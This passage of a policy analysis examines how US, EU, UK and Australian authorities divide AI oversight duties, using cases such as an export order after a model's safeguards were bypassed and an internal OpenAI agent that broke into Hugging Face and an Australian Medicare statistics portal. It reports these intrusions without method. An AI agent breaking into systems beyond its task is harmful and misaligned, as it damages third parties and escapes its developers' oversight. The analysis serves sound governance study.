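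A private company noticed the problem, a cabinet secretary decided what to do about it, and Anthropic carried out the shutdown. It is harder to say who in government evaluated the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks". When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of Commerce and named CAISI, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Commerce has not published a record showing whether they reached that view of the old safeguards before 12 June, so it is unclear whether the restriction went ahead despite the testers' opinion or without it.

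### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The government gave more than one reason. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Officials talking to Anthropic focused on the bypassed safeguard. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the safeguards could fail in a way that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to repair Fable or withdraw it. An anonymous official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of begging.

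Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It had received only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, so recalling models on this basis would halt nearly every new release. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

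The public evidence on this finding favours Anthropic. In its later tests, much weaker models reproduced the most serious result in Amazon's report, and the security experts who signed the open letter sided with it. However, Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and most of these tests are its own. The government may also have had information it could not publish. But if other companies' models could do the same work, restricting Fable alone would have denied a foreign intelligence service very little. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control those other models.

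Relations between the two sides were already bad. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. This history explains why many observers suspected that the June order was retaliation, though it does not show that it was. Because Commerce had issued the order in a private letter with no published criteria, it had no good way to answer that suspicion.

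### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

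Lawyers mainly doubt that anything was being exported. A customer abroad types a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers in the United States. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. This is decent evidence, though legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has.

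Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that chatting with a model releases such technology, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or code. The Commerce Department's best counterargument may be distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on a huge number of another model's answers. The essay responds that the rule excludes compiled software, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. That comparison is convincing for an ordinary customer, but less so for a laboratory that sends millions of prompts.

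Other objections concern the order's breadth and procedure. The provision on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, but the letter applied to Canadians and Britons too. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order annulled. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler answered in July that BIS does not need an interagency review to send an "is informed" letter.

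The power looks strongest where a foreign company or foreign employee would receive the weights themselves, and weakest where customers only use a model over the internet. In June, Commerce used it mostly to control this kind of remote access. Legion LegalTech sued, but the controls ended a week later, before any court had ruled, and a judge may now find little left to decide. A regulator planning to rely on this power should assume that a determined developer could challenge it and might win.

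The letter did, however, take both models offline within hours. BIS acted three days after the launch, relying on someone else's report. It moved this quickly because it skipped the steps that would have tested whether the order was justified. The European Commission, by contrast, would probably want to evaluate a model first.

The Atlantic Council would restore one of those steps. CAISI would review models, BIS would restrict them only on a written finding from CAISI, and CISA would contribute information about threats. The think tank acknowledges that developers, who share models with CAISI voluntarily, may stop if what they share can lead to a shutdown. It therefore recommends that the threshold for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

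### How voluntary the review is now

The episode also affected OpenAI. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, it introduced GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for this. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events as licensing in practice, though not in name. The group is a liberal critic of the administration, but Kessler's testimony gives its reading considerable support. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the path in the June order.

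A developer still commits no federal offence by launching a model without the review. It breaks the law only if it supplies the model without a licence after BIS has sent it a letter saying that it needs one. The public may not know that such a letter exists.

The administration reportedly finished the framework for the review in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covers. Members of Congress have introduced bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would set clearer rules.

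### General law at the FTC and the Justice Department

Export controls are of little use against an agent that breaks into computers, which leaves agencies with broader mandates to respond. OpenAI had not released the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, so the Bureau of Industry and Security had no supply to foreign customers to forbid.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, order a company to stop and ask a court for an injunction, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of that prohibition. It is better placed to act against a developer that lies about its safeguards than against an intrusion into another company's servers, because it has to show substantial injury to consumers before it can call a practice unfair. It also has no standing access to developers' logs,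 so in practice it would start from a complaint or a news report.

The Justice Department is responsible for criminal prosecutions. Executive Order 14409 makes AI-assisted break-ins a priority and names the federal statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud as laws to use against them. These statutes apply to a criminal who directs an AI agent at a bank and, provided that investigators can find the thief, to a stolen copy of a model. Whether they apply to a developer whose agent escaped from a test depends on the unresolved question of intent. The department would also prosecute any criminal breach of Lutnick's letter under the 2018 Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations of export controls.

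### Incident reports in California and New York

California and New York have imposed reporting duties on AI developers, which Congress has not. In each state, one body receives the reports and another brings the lawsuits.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
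| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Who may sue for penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California has a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, so the Office may learn of the most urgent cases after local police do.

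SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect a developer or stop a model. The office collects and reviews reports and, from 2027, publishes an anonymised summary every year. It "may" send an incident report to other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but it does not have to, even if the recipient could act on the incident. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Victims cannot claim damages under the Act, but employees can sue over retaliation for raising concerns.

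Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but California can penalise only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model and few sales could fail to report an incident without facing a fine under the Act.

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, an essay on the law's politics, reports that the final version kept the 72-hour deadline and the higher penalties but replaced mandatory safety duties with transparency requirements, as California had done. New York seems to have chosen the better recipient for reports, because a department that supervises banks and insurers is used to reading filings sceptically and asking for more, whereas an emergency-services office mainly coordinates disaster response. The new office will still need the attorney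 general to take a developer to court.

Both statutes define a critical safety incident narrowly. An agent that steals credentials without injuring anyone will often fall outside the definition, so the attorney general may learn of it from news reports. California's lawsuit against OpenAI avoided this problem because unfair competition and public nuisance claims do not depend on an incident report.

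The federal government may try to remove these state mandates. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. If it challenges these mandates, the department would be opposing laws that require developers to report some of the AI-assisted hacking it prosecutes.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

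Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Amazon, whose researchers had prompted the June order, did not sign.

The two-page document describes four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The signatories also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.

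The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead that body, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies agreed:

- by 31 December 2026, to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
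- by 31 January 2027, to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- by the same date, to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

These promises could improve detection inside the companies. For instance, an auditor examining how OpenAI handles internal alerts might have found the weakness that let its staff dismiss the warning in June. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the controls should prevent models from entering technical systems "in unexpected ways". This wording nearly describes the Hugging Face case, and it applies to models in training as well as released ones.

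How much the auditors find will depend on the terms each company negotiates. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies have also set no deadline for finishing an audit. Under the four layers, the findings go to the company's own board. The published terms do not require an auditor who discovers an escaped agent to tell CAISI, the FBI or the company whose servers the agent has entered.

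The accord also sets no penalty for breaking these commitments. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken a promise to the president but no regulation, although the president has other ways to put pressure on it. The FTC might have a deception case if a company falsely told the public that independent auditors were checking its models. It would be much harder for the FTC to act against a company that said nothing about its auditors or hired undemanding ones.

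## Finding the gaps: rules nobody monitors, testers without powers and reports that arrive late

A list of powers can make a division of work look more complete than it is. Seven federal bodies in the United States have some role in supervising AI, yet none of them had a duty to look for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It helps to find gaps like this with a grid that has a row for each of the six tasks: notice, identify, decide, stop, penalise and repair. The columns show which body must do the task, which body can do it, and how the case reaches whoever does the next task.

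### Filling in the grid

1. Choose one concrete case and describe it in a sentence or two. A grid for "AI incidents" in general will always look full, because some agency covers some of them.
2. For each task, name the body that has to do it and the legal provision that obliges it. A provision that an agency "may" act belongs in the next column, and a habit of answering complaints belongs in neither.
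3. Name the body that has the power to do the task, and check that the power reaches this company and this kind of model.
4. Write down the hand-over: who has to tell whom, by when and at what address.
5. Leave a blank wherever nobody can point to a provision, and mark any row in which two bodies hold the same power.

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an in-house model. The model breaks into another company's servers and copies some credentials, but nobody is hurt. The public authorities' part of the grid would look roughly like this.

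| Task | Who must do it | Who can do it | How the case moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Blank | Blank, unless the developer or the victim finds the intrusion in its own logs | Either company may call the FBI; California's SB 53 will often require no report, since nobody was hurt |
| Identify | Blank | Federal investigators; the state attorney general | Blank |
| Decide | Blank | The Justice Department under computer-crime law; the attorney general under general state law | Blank |
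| Stop | Blank | A court, if the attorney general asks for an order | Blank |
| Penalise | Blank | A court, if either of them brings a case | Blank |
| Repair | Blank | A court, if the victim sues | The case ends here |

The duties column is entirely empty, but some blanks are harmless. Prosecutors nearly everywhere choose which cases to bring, and few people would want a law forcing them to pursue every intrusion. The blanks beside "notice" and "stop" are more serious. If nobody notices the intrusion, there is no case to decide, and if nobody can stop the agent quickly, the damage continues while lawyers argue about the statute.

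Five faults turn up repeatedly in grids like this one, and each has a sign that an outsider can look for.

| Fault | On the grid | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | Nobody has a duty to notice | Authorities learn of breaches from the press, or from the company that caused them |
| A detector without powers | The body that notices appears in no later row | Its findings lead to letters and publications while the model stays in use |
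| An enforcer without information | A body has strong powers, but no hand-over leads to it | Its first letter to a company asks what has happened |
| A report sent to the wrong desk | The hand-over ends at a body or mailbox that cannot act | Days pass between delivery and the first decision |
| Two bodies each waiting | Two bodies share a row, and each needs something from the other | They discuss whose case it is, and nobody gathers evidence |

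In November 2026, the European Commission had enforcement powers but lacked information, and had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been. Cases where two agencies each wait for the other to act are harder to document, because agencies rarely publish their correspondence about who should handle a case. But the EU's rules make this possible. A national authority that refers a case to the AI Office may wait four months for an answer, and the AI Office may know nothing about the product except what the national authority has sent.

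### Bans that name no watcher

The best count of these faults comes from Schwab and colleagues, who examined rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the European Union. They chose places that influence AI policy but have no frontier developer, including Kenya, Peru, Japan, France and the UK. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched official sources and found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that met their criteria. They then coded 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a result. An AI model helped extract most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

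Of the 127 prohibitions in the collection, about 71 (56%) do not specify who would detect a breach. Of the rest, about 31 (over half) rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, 17 (30%) do not clearly name a monitor, and 8 (14%) name an outside one. The outside monitors include a Japanese ministry that buys AI systems, the police in Taiwan and, in Singapore, a returning officer, who runs elections. No prohibition in the sample assigns monitoring to an AI safety institute or the EU's AI Office.

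Absolute bans are the most likely to lack a detection mechanism, with 27 of the 39 naming none. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans usually appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to a company's reputation. Conditional bans more often belong to an administrative system that already has inspectors.

These figures overstate the problem for some offences. Criminal codes seldom specify who will notice a burglary, but householders report burglaries anyway. A ban on making sexual images of real people with AI can work similarly, because the person in the image may complain. But launching a system without the required filing has no obvious victim, and neither does a dangerous capability in a model that never leaves the company. If nobody is assigned to look for breaches in those cases, detection depends on luck or a whistleblower.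 About three-fifths of the prohibitions on what a system can do have no detection mechanism, although testing before release could reveal a breach.

The study also has limits. Schwab and colleagues coded what the texts require and did not observe what officials do. An expert on Japan whom they interviewed said that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a count of binding rules will understate the pressure on them. The researchers left out defence and national security, where intelligence agencies may do some of the missing detection. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages describe only these twenty places. They also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores so well.

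### Reports with no deadline or reader

Schwab and colleagues break a duty to report incidents into four parts: someone to receive the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting. Nineteen of those carry no consequence, and only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of the three are in EU law, and the third applies to Brazilian courts. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have no reporting duty of their own.

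Some governments route AI incidents through reporting channels built for other problems, such as data breaches or suspicious payments. This is quick to set up, and the regulator already knows the companies. But the channels keep their original reporting triggers, so a company may not have to report an AI failure that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and moves no suspicious money, however alarming the model's behaviour was. Israel got round this by telling banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when they suspect someone has used generative AI or a deepfake.

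Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing large-scale risks require anyone to send the result to a named authority. This matters little when the authority did the assessment itself, but without that requirement a developer can find a serious problem in its model, keep the assessment in its own files and still comply fully.

No provision in the sample requires anyone to combine reports from different developers, either. Each company reports on its own model, so a fault that appeared once in each of five models could look like five minor incidents. This gap is easy to miss on a grid that covers a single case. One remedy is to fill in a second grid for a pattern of small incidents and ask who would see all of them.

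### A tester without powers

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The others can publish a result or tell the developer, but they cannot order a change.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a tester without powers, because nobody seriously disputes its expertise. But it has no statutory mandate and sees only the models that companies choose to submit. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that a parliamentary committee found British regulators have no powers to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks. On the grid, the institute would appear under "notice" and the "stop" row would be blank.

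The weakness became visible in September 2026. The institute wrote in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* notes that the report relied on two anonymous sources. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how secure this access was, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

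British governments have considered a legal basis for the institute for some time. *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from the Society for Computers & Law, describes a government commitment to put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. That would have made the institute more permanent, but would not necessarily have let it compel anyone. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether ministers planned to give it statutory powers, the government made no commitment and argued that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

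The House of Commons business committee now wants a regulator separate from the institute. Under its proposal, described in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, and suspend services. The committee also listed the lack of a power to demand access to models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

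There is a decent argument for leaving the tester without powers. Developers may speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine them, and the institute obtained early access to models under voluntary agreements while the European Commission was still asking for it. Separating the bodies would preserve only part of this advantage. If the institute's findings go to a regulator that can suspend a service, a developer has much the same reason for caution whether the two organisations are separate or merged. The new regulator would therefore have to come with a legal right of access, or it might have strong powers but fewer test results.

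Even with that right, a British regulator could not easily make an American company hand over a model against its government's wishes, though it could keep Mythos off the British market until Anthropic allowed a test. To fill some of the blanks on the grid, a country without a frontier developer would need an agreement with the American government as well as its own legislation.

The government's current plans are more modest. Narayan proposed changes to a cyber-security bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*,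 that the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for developers to report incidents and for independent experts to assess them. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he "offered" companies the institute's help, which implies that the system would still be voluntary.

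### Models that never leave the company

A tester can at least ask for a model it knows about, but when a company uses a model only in-house, an authority may not know the model exists. Kwon and Casper argue that this leaves regulators with a circular problem, in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

Normally a regulator first establishes that an activity falls under its authority. It then demands information, judges whether the company has complied and enforces the rules if it has not. With an in-house model, the regulator cannot complete the first step, because it needs to know how much computing power was used to train the model, what the model can do and how staff use it. It has no right to demand that information until it has established that the law applies.

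Regulators learn only a little from existing reporting duties. California and New York collect quarterly summaries, but these need not include the underlying test results, and neither state has a way to verify what a company writes. Under the EU's code of practice, developers must give the AI Office a detailed report when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The company also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. If engineers retrain a model a little every day, they can call each change minor even as the changes add up to a large one.

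The argument is right about laws that only let an agency demand documents "on request". It is less convincing for laws in general, because a legislature can place the first duty on the developer instead of the model. Training a frontier model takes so much money and hardware that outsiders can name most of the companies capable of it. New York's register of developers relies on this. If each registered company also had to declare any internal model above a set size, the regulator would have specific models to ask about.

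Kwon and Casper discuss two ways a law could decide which internal models should count. One is a functional test based on what the model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems with weaker safeguards. The other is a mechanical limit, such as the total computing power the company has used to run the model. The functional test follows the danger more closely, but the regulator would depend on the company's own description. The mechanical limit is easier to check but will sometimes catch a harmless model or miss a risky one. It seems the better starting point for a regulator that does not yet know which models exist.

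A company could still break the law by declaring nothing, so Kwon and Casper treat whistleblower protection as essential, but they found none in New York's law.

### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website and nobody in Australia noticed. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The site belongs to the agency Services Australia and publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI and the government say it did not reach patients' personal information.

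On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from them. The step at which Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, comes from its earlier report on the breach.

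| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | |
| By Wednesday 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | Up to 54 days |
| Thursday 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for tip-offs from the public | At least 29 days |
| Friday 11 September, 2.12 pm | Cyber-security staff find the email | 35½ hours |
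| Tuesday 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Signals Directorate | 4 days |
| About Saturday 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 4 days |

OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* and other reports give 84 days because they combine the American date of the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later, 92 days after the breach. Roughly 59% of those 92 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident, 32% while OpenAI knew but had not told Australia, and 10% inside the Australian government.

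Reorganising the Australian agencies would not have shortened the first 54 days, because none of them had any information to pass on. To detect the breach sooner, Services Australia could have watched the portal more closely. The government's inquiry is examining why the security agencies missed the breach, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI could have checked its agent's actions when the run finished, but instead found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of runs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

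Looking back in this way is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its search for past misbehaviour, using about 7,000 processors to work through 50 petabytes of data. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A duty to check each run soon after it ends would probably cost less per incident, and the checks would find agents while their traces were fresh.

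The next 29 days are the easiest to shorten by law. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributes them to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon told the hearing that the company had since learned to notify people even when it has only some of the facts. Counted from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the email, and California's 15-day deadline would have required one by 27 August, 14 days before it.

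But both of those laws would probably have missed the breach, since nobody was hurt. Australia had even less to rely on. Schwab and colleagues found 45 provisions on general-purpose AI there, but only two concerned incident reporting, and the one that applied to developers was guidance. A duty on victims to report, which Polo fears the UK will adopt, would have produced no report here, because the victim did not know about the breach.

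A clearer division of duties would have helped most directly during the nine days the email spent inside government. OpenAI wrote to the wrong desk. Gallagher admitted that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Even a daily check should have found the email within 24 hours, so somebody missed it the first time. Staff found it on a Friday afternoon but didn't begin to validate it until the Monday, although the agency has a 24-hour cyber-security centre.

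Services Australia told the Signals Directorate only after it had confirmed the weakness. Caution was understandable with a mailbox full of hoaxes, but the two agencies could have checked the claim together. If a rule had required any notice from an AI developer to go to a duty officer at the directorate within hours, with copies to the coordinator and the AI Safety Institute, the nine days might have been reduced to one or two. The rule would also have brought in the institute before the main technical questions had been settled, and its staff presumably know more about how AI agents behave than a benefits agency does.

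That improvement would have reduced the total from 92 days to about 84. The mailbox was embarrassing, and ministers were right to complain about it, but it caused little of the delay. The delay did little known harm this time. The vulnerable portal stayed open for almost three months, and a deliberate intruder could have exploited it, but Services Australia has since closed the portal and moved the data.

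The government has set up a taskforce under the prime minister's department to decide whether government procedures suit AI incidents and whether anyone broke the law. Its members include Services Australia and the Signals Directorate, which both handled the notice and are now helping to review how the government handled it. The findings will inform AI legislation that the government plans for 2027, and ministers are considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The trigger for reporting will matter as much as the deadline. Ministers described the effects of the breach as relatively minor, so a duty to report only serious harm would let the company decide whether to report a similar breach.

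## Choosing between one authority, a lead agency and overlapping mandates

A government that finds a duty no regulator holds has four main ways to assign it. It can give every task to one authority, or give detection to one body and enforcement to another. It can keep several regulators and name one to lead each case. It can deliberately give two bodies the same task, so that one may catch what the other misses.

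Few governments can choose freely how to divide duties among regulators. The average American law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, explain that members of Congress like to enlarge the agencies their own committees oversee. Lawmakers who disagree may also split a task between two agencies because neither side would accept the other's favourite alone. Many divisions are accidental, since each new law adds to the last. The committees, officials and industries that benefit from a division will defend it, so anyone allocating duties for AI will usually be amending an old arrangement.

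### One authority for everything

A single authority does not have to wait for another agency and cannot blame one for failures. Companies know where to send reports, and scarce specialists work in one place. Bringing those specialists together is the main reason for supervising frontier models from Brussels.

American experience with merging agencies is discouraging. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress combined more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi think that only a national emergency made this politically possible, and they consider it highly debatable whether the government works better as a result. Disputes over drug trafficking cases continued, and Congress's auditors found that they could lead to duplicate investigations and even endanger officers. Freeman and Rossi argue that merging the financial regulators would likewise turn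 a coordination problem between agencies into one inside an agency.

That is a fair warning, but a merger does make it faster to share information. A director can order two units to share a file the same evening, whereas two agencies may need a statute or months of negotiation. The greater danger of a single authority is that if it is short of staff or too friendly with the companies it supervises, no other agency will catch the cases it misses. Dividing authority also makes it more expensive for an industry to win over its regulators, because it has to lobby several of them.

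A single authority is best suited to an unfiled launch, because the body that keeps the register can check it against the products on the market, and the missing entry is most of the evidence it needs. This arrangement works much less well for a stolen copy or an intruding agent. Those cases need search warrants and prosecutors, and few legislatures would give an AI regulator its own police force.

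### A detector and a separate enforcer

The main argument for separation is impartiality. Freeman and Rossi describe the American system for workplace safety, in which one agency sets standards and inspects employers while a separate commission hears the claims against them. They treat this as a model example of two bodies that should stay separate. But this system divides duties only after inspection. Separating inspection from enforcement is a bigger step, because the enforcer then depends on another body to bring it cases.

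An illustration with invented numbers gives a sense of the cost. Suppose that a detector notices 80% of unauthorised deployments and hands over 70% of the cases it notices, and that the enforcer acts on 90% of the cases it receives. The share of deployments they stop is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504,

or about half. Neither agency would look especially bad in its own annual report. Since each figure is a share of the cases that reach that step, the multiplication does not require the steps to be independent.

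With the same numbers, raising the hand-over rate from 70% to 90% would bring the total to 65%, while raising detection from 80% to 90% would bring it to only 57%. A merged authority with no hand-over would match the separate agencies if it detected 56% of cases. If it lost a tenth of its cases between its own units, it would have to detect 62%. On these figures, merging is worthwhile unless it makes detection much worse, which could happen if developers stopped talking to testers who can fine them.

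Separating detection from enforcement fails when the detector's findings do not reach anyone with the power to act, or when the enforcer treats a lack of reports from the detector as proof that nothing is wrong. Germany split responsibility for checking company accounts between two bodies until the fraud at the payments firm Wirecard discredited the arrangement.

Forbidden supply is the best match because an agency that restricts exports needs a technical reason, and a separate tester can provide one that the company and the courts will take seriously. Requiring a tester's finding first, as the Atlantic Council proposes, would delay export restrictions, but a legislature could let the enforcer restrict exports for a few days while the tester works.

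### A lead agency over several regulators

With a lead agency, the existing regulators keep their powers and their knowledge of fields such as banking and medicine, and one of them directs the case.

American food safety shows the risks of spreading responsibility widely. Freeman and Rossi count 15 federal agencies with a part in it, and cite a newspaper report of 71 agreements between agencies. The Food and Drug Administration has the principal role, but the Department of Agriculture regulates meat, poultry and processed eggs. In 2008 Congress's auditors found inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination and poor use of resources. Having a principal regulator evidently did not help much when other agencies could act independently on the products they regulated.

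A lead agency therefore needs some means of making the others cooperate. Freeman and Rossi rank the duties a legislature can impose by how far they restrict the agency that wants to act, then consider broader forms of cooperation. The applications to AI below are illustrations.

| Tool | Existing American example | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to consult | The environmental agency may consult others before it registers a pesticide | A bank supervisor may ask an AI safety institute about a suspicious agent |
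| Duty to consult | Federal agencies must consult wildlife agencies about actions that could threaten protected species | An export-control agency must ask the institute before it restricts a model |
| Concurrence | Several agencies may have to approve a power line across federal land | Two agencies must sign before a model goes offline |
| Interagency agreement | The food-safety agencies divide work by written agreement | The police and the institute agree who will preserve an agent's logs |
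| Joint rules | Environmental and road-safety agencies wrote vehicle rules together | Several regulators accept one incident form |

A legislature can require an agency to answer another's advice publicly, or to follow it by default. Both options are stronger than a duty to consult but weaker than requiring full concurrence. Even a duty to consult can give the advising agency a veto in practice. For example, an agency that ignores the wildlife agencies' advice risks penalties and defeat in court. Permission to consult adds little, because agencies can normally talk to each other without it.

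Most policymaking between American agencies is voluntary, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi mention a group of career officials from several departments who have met over lunch for 25 years to compare notes. Such contacts are valuable and cost almost nothing. But they have no fixed membership or responsibilities, so they are of limited use when somebody has to decide urgently whether to cut off a server.

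Two replies qualify Freeman and Rossi's optimism about coordination. Biber (2012), in *The More the Merrier*, objects that most of this literature, including their article, concentrates on outside pressure from Congress, the White House and the courts, when cooperation also depends on the agencies' own staff. An agency run by lawyers may resist a task that engineers would welcome, and officials with a strong sense of mission may ignore work that does not fit it. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that coordination required by statute can make it unclear who within the executive is accountable for a decision, for example when five agencies have approved it.

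Both objections are good reasons to give the lead agency a narrow but real power, such as setting deadlines for the other regulators. Without such a power, it may get the blame for delays it cannot prevent.

A lead agency suits cases involving a stolen copy of an AI model, especially when a buyer runs it on rented servers abroad. The police can investigate the theft, an export-control agency can handle the transfer abroad, and an intelligence service may know who the buyer is. The cloud company has the customer's payment details. No agency can finish the case alone, and if each approaches the cloud company separately, someone may accidentally warn the thief. The police or prosecutors should normally lead, because careless handling of the evidence could ruin a trial.

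### Overlap as insurance

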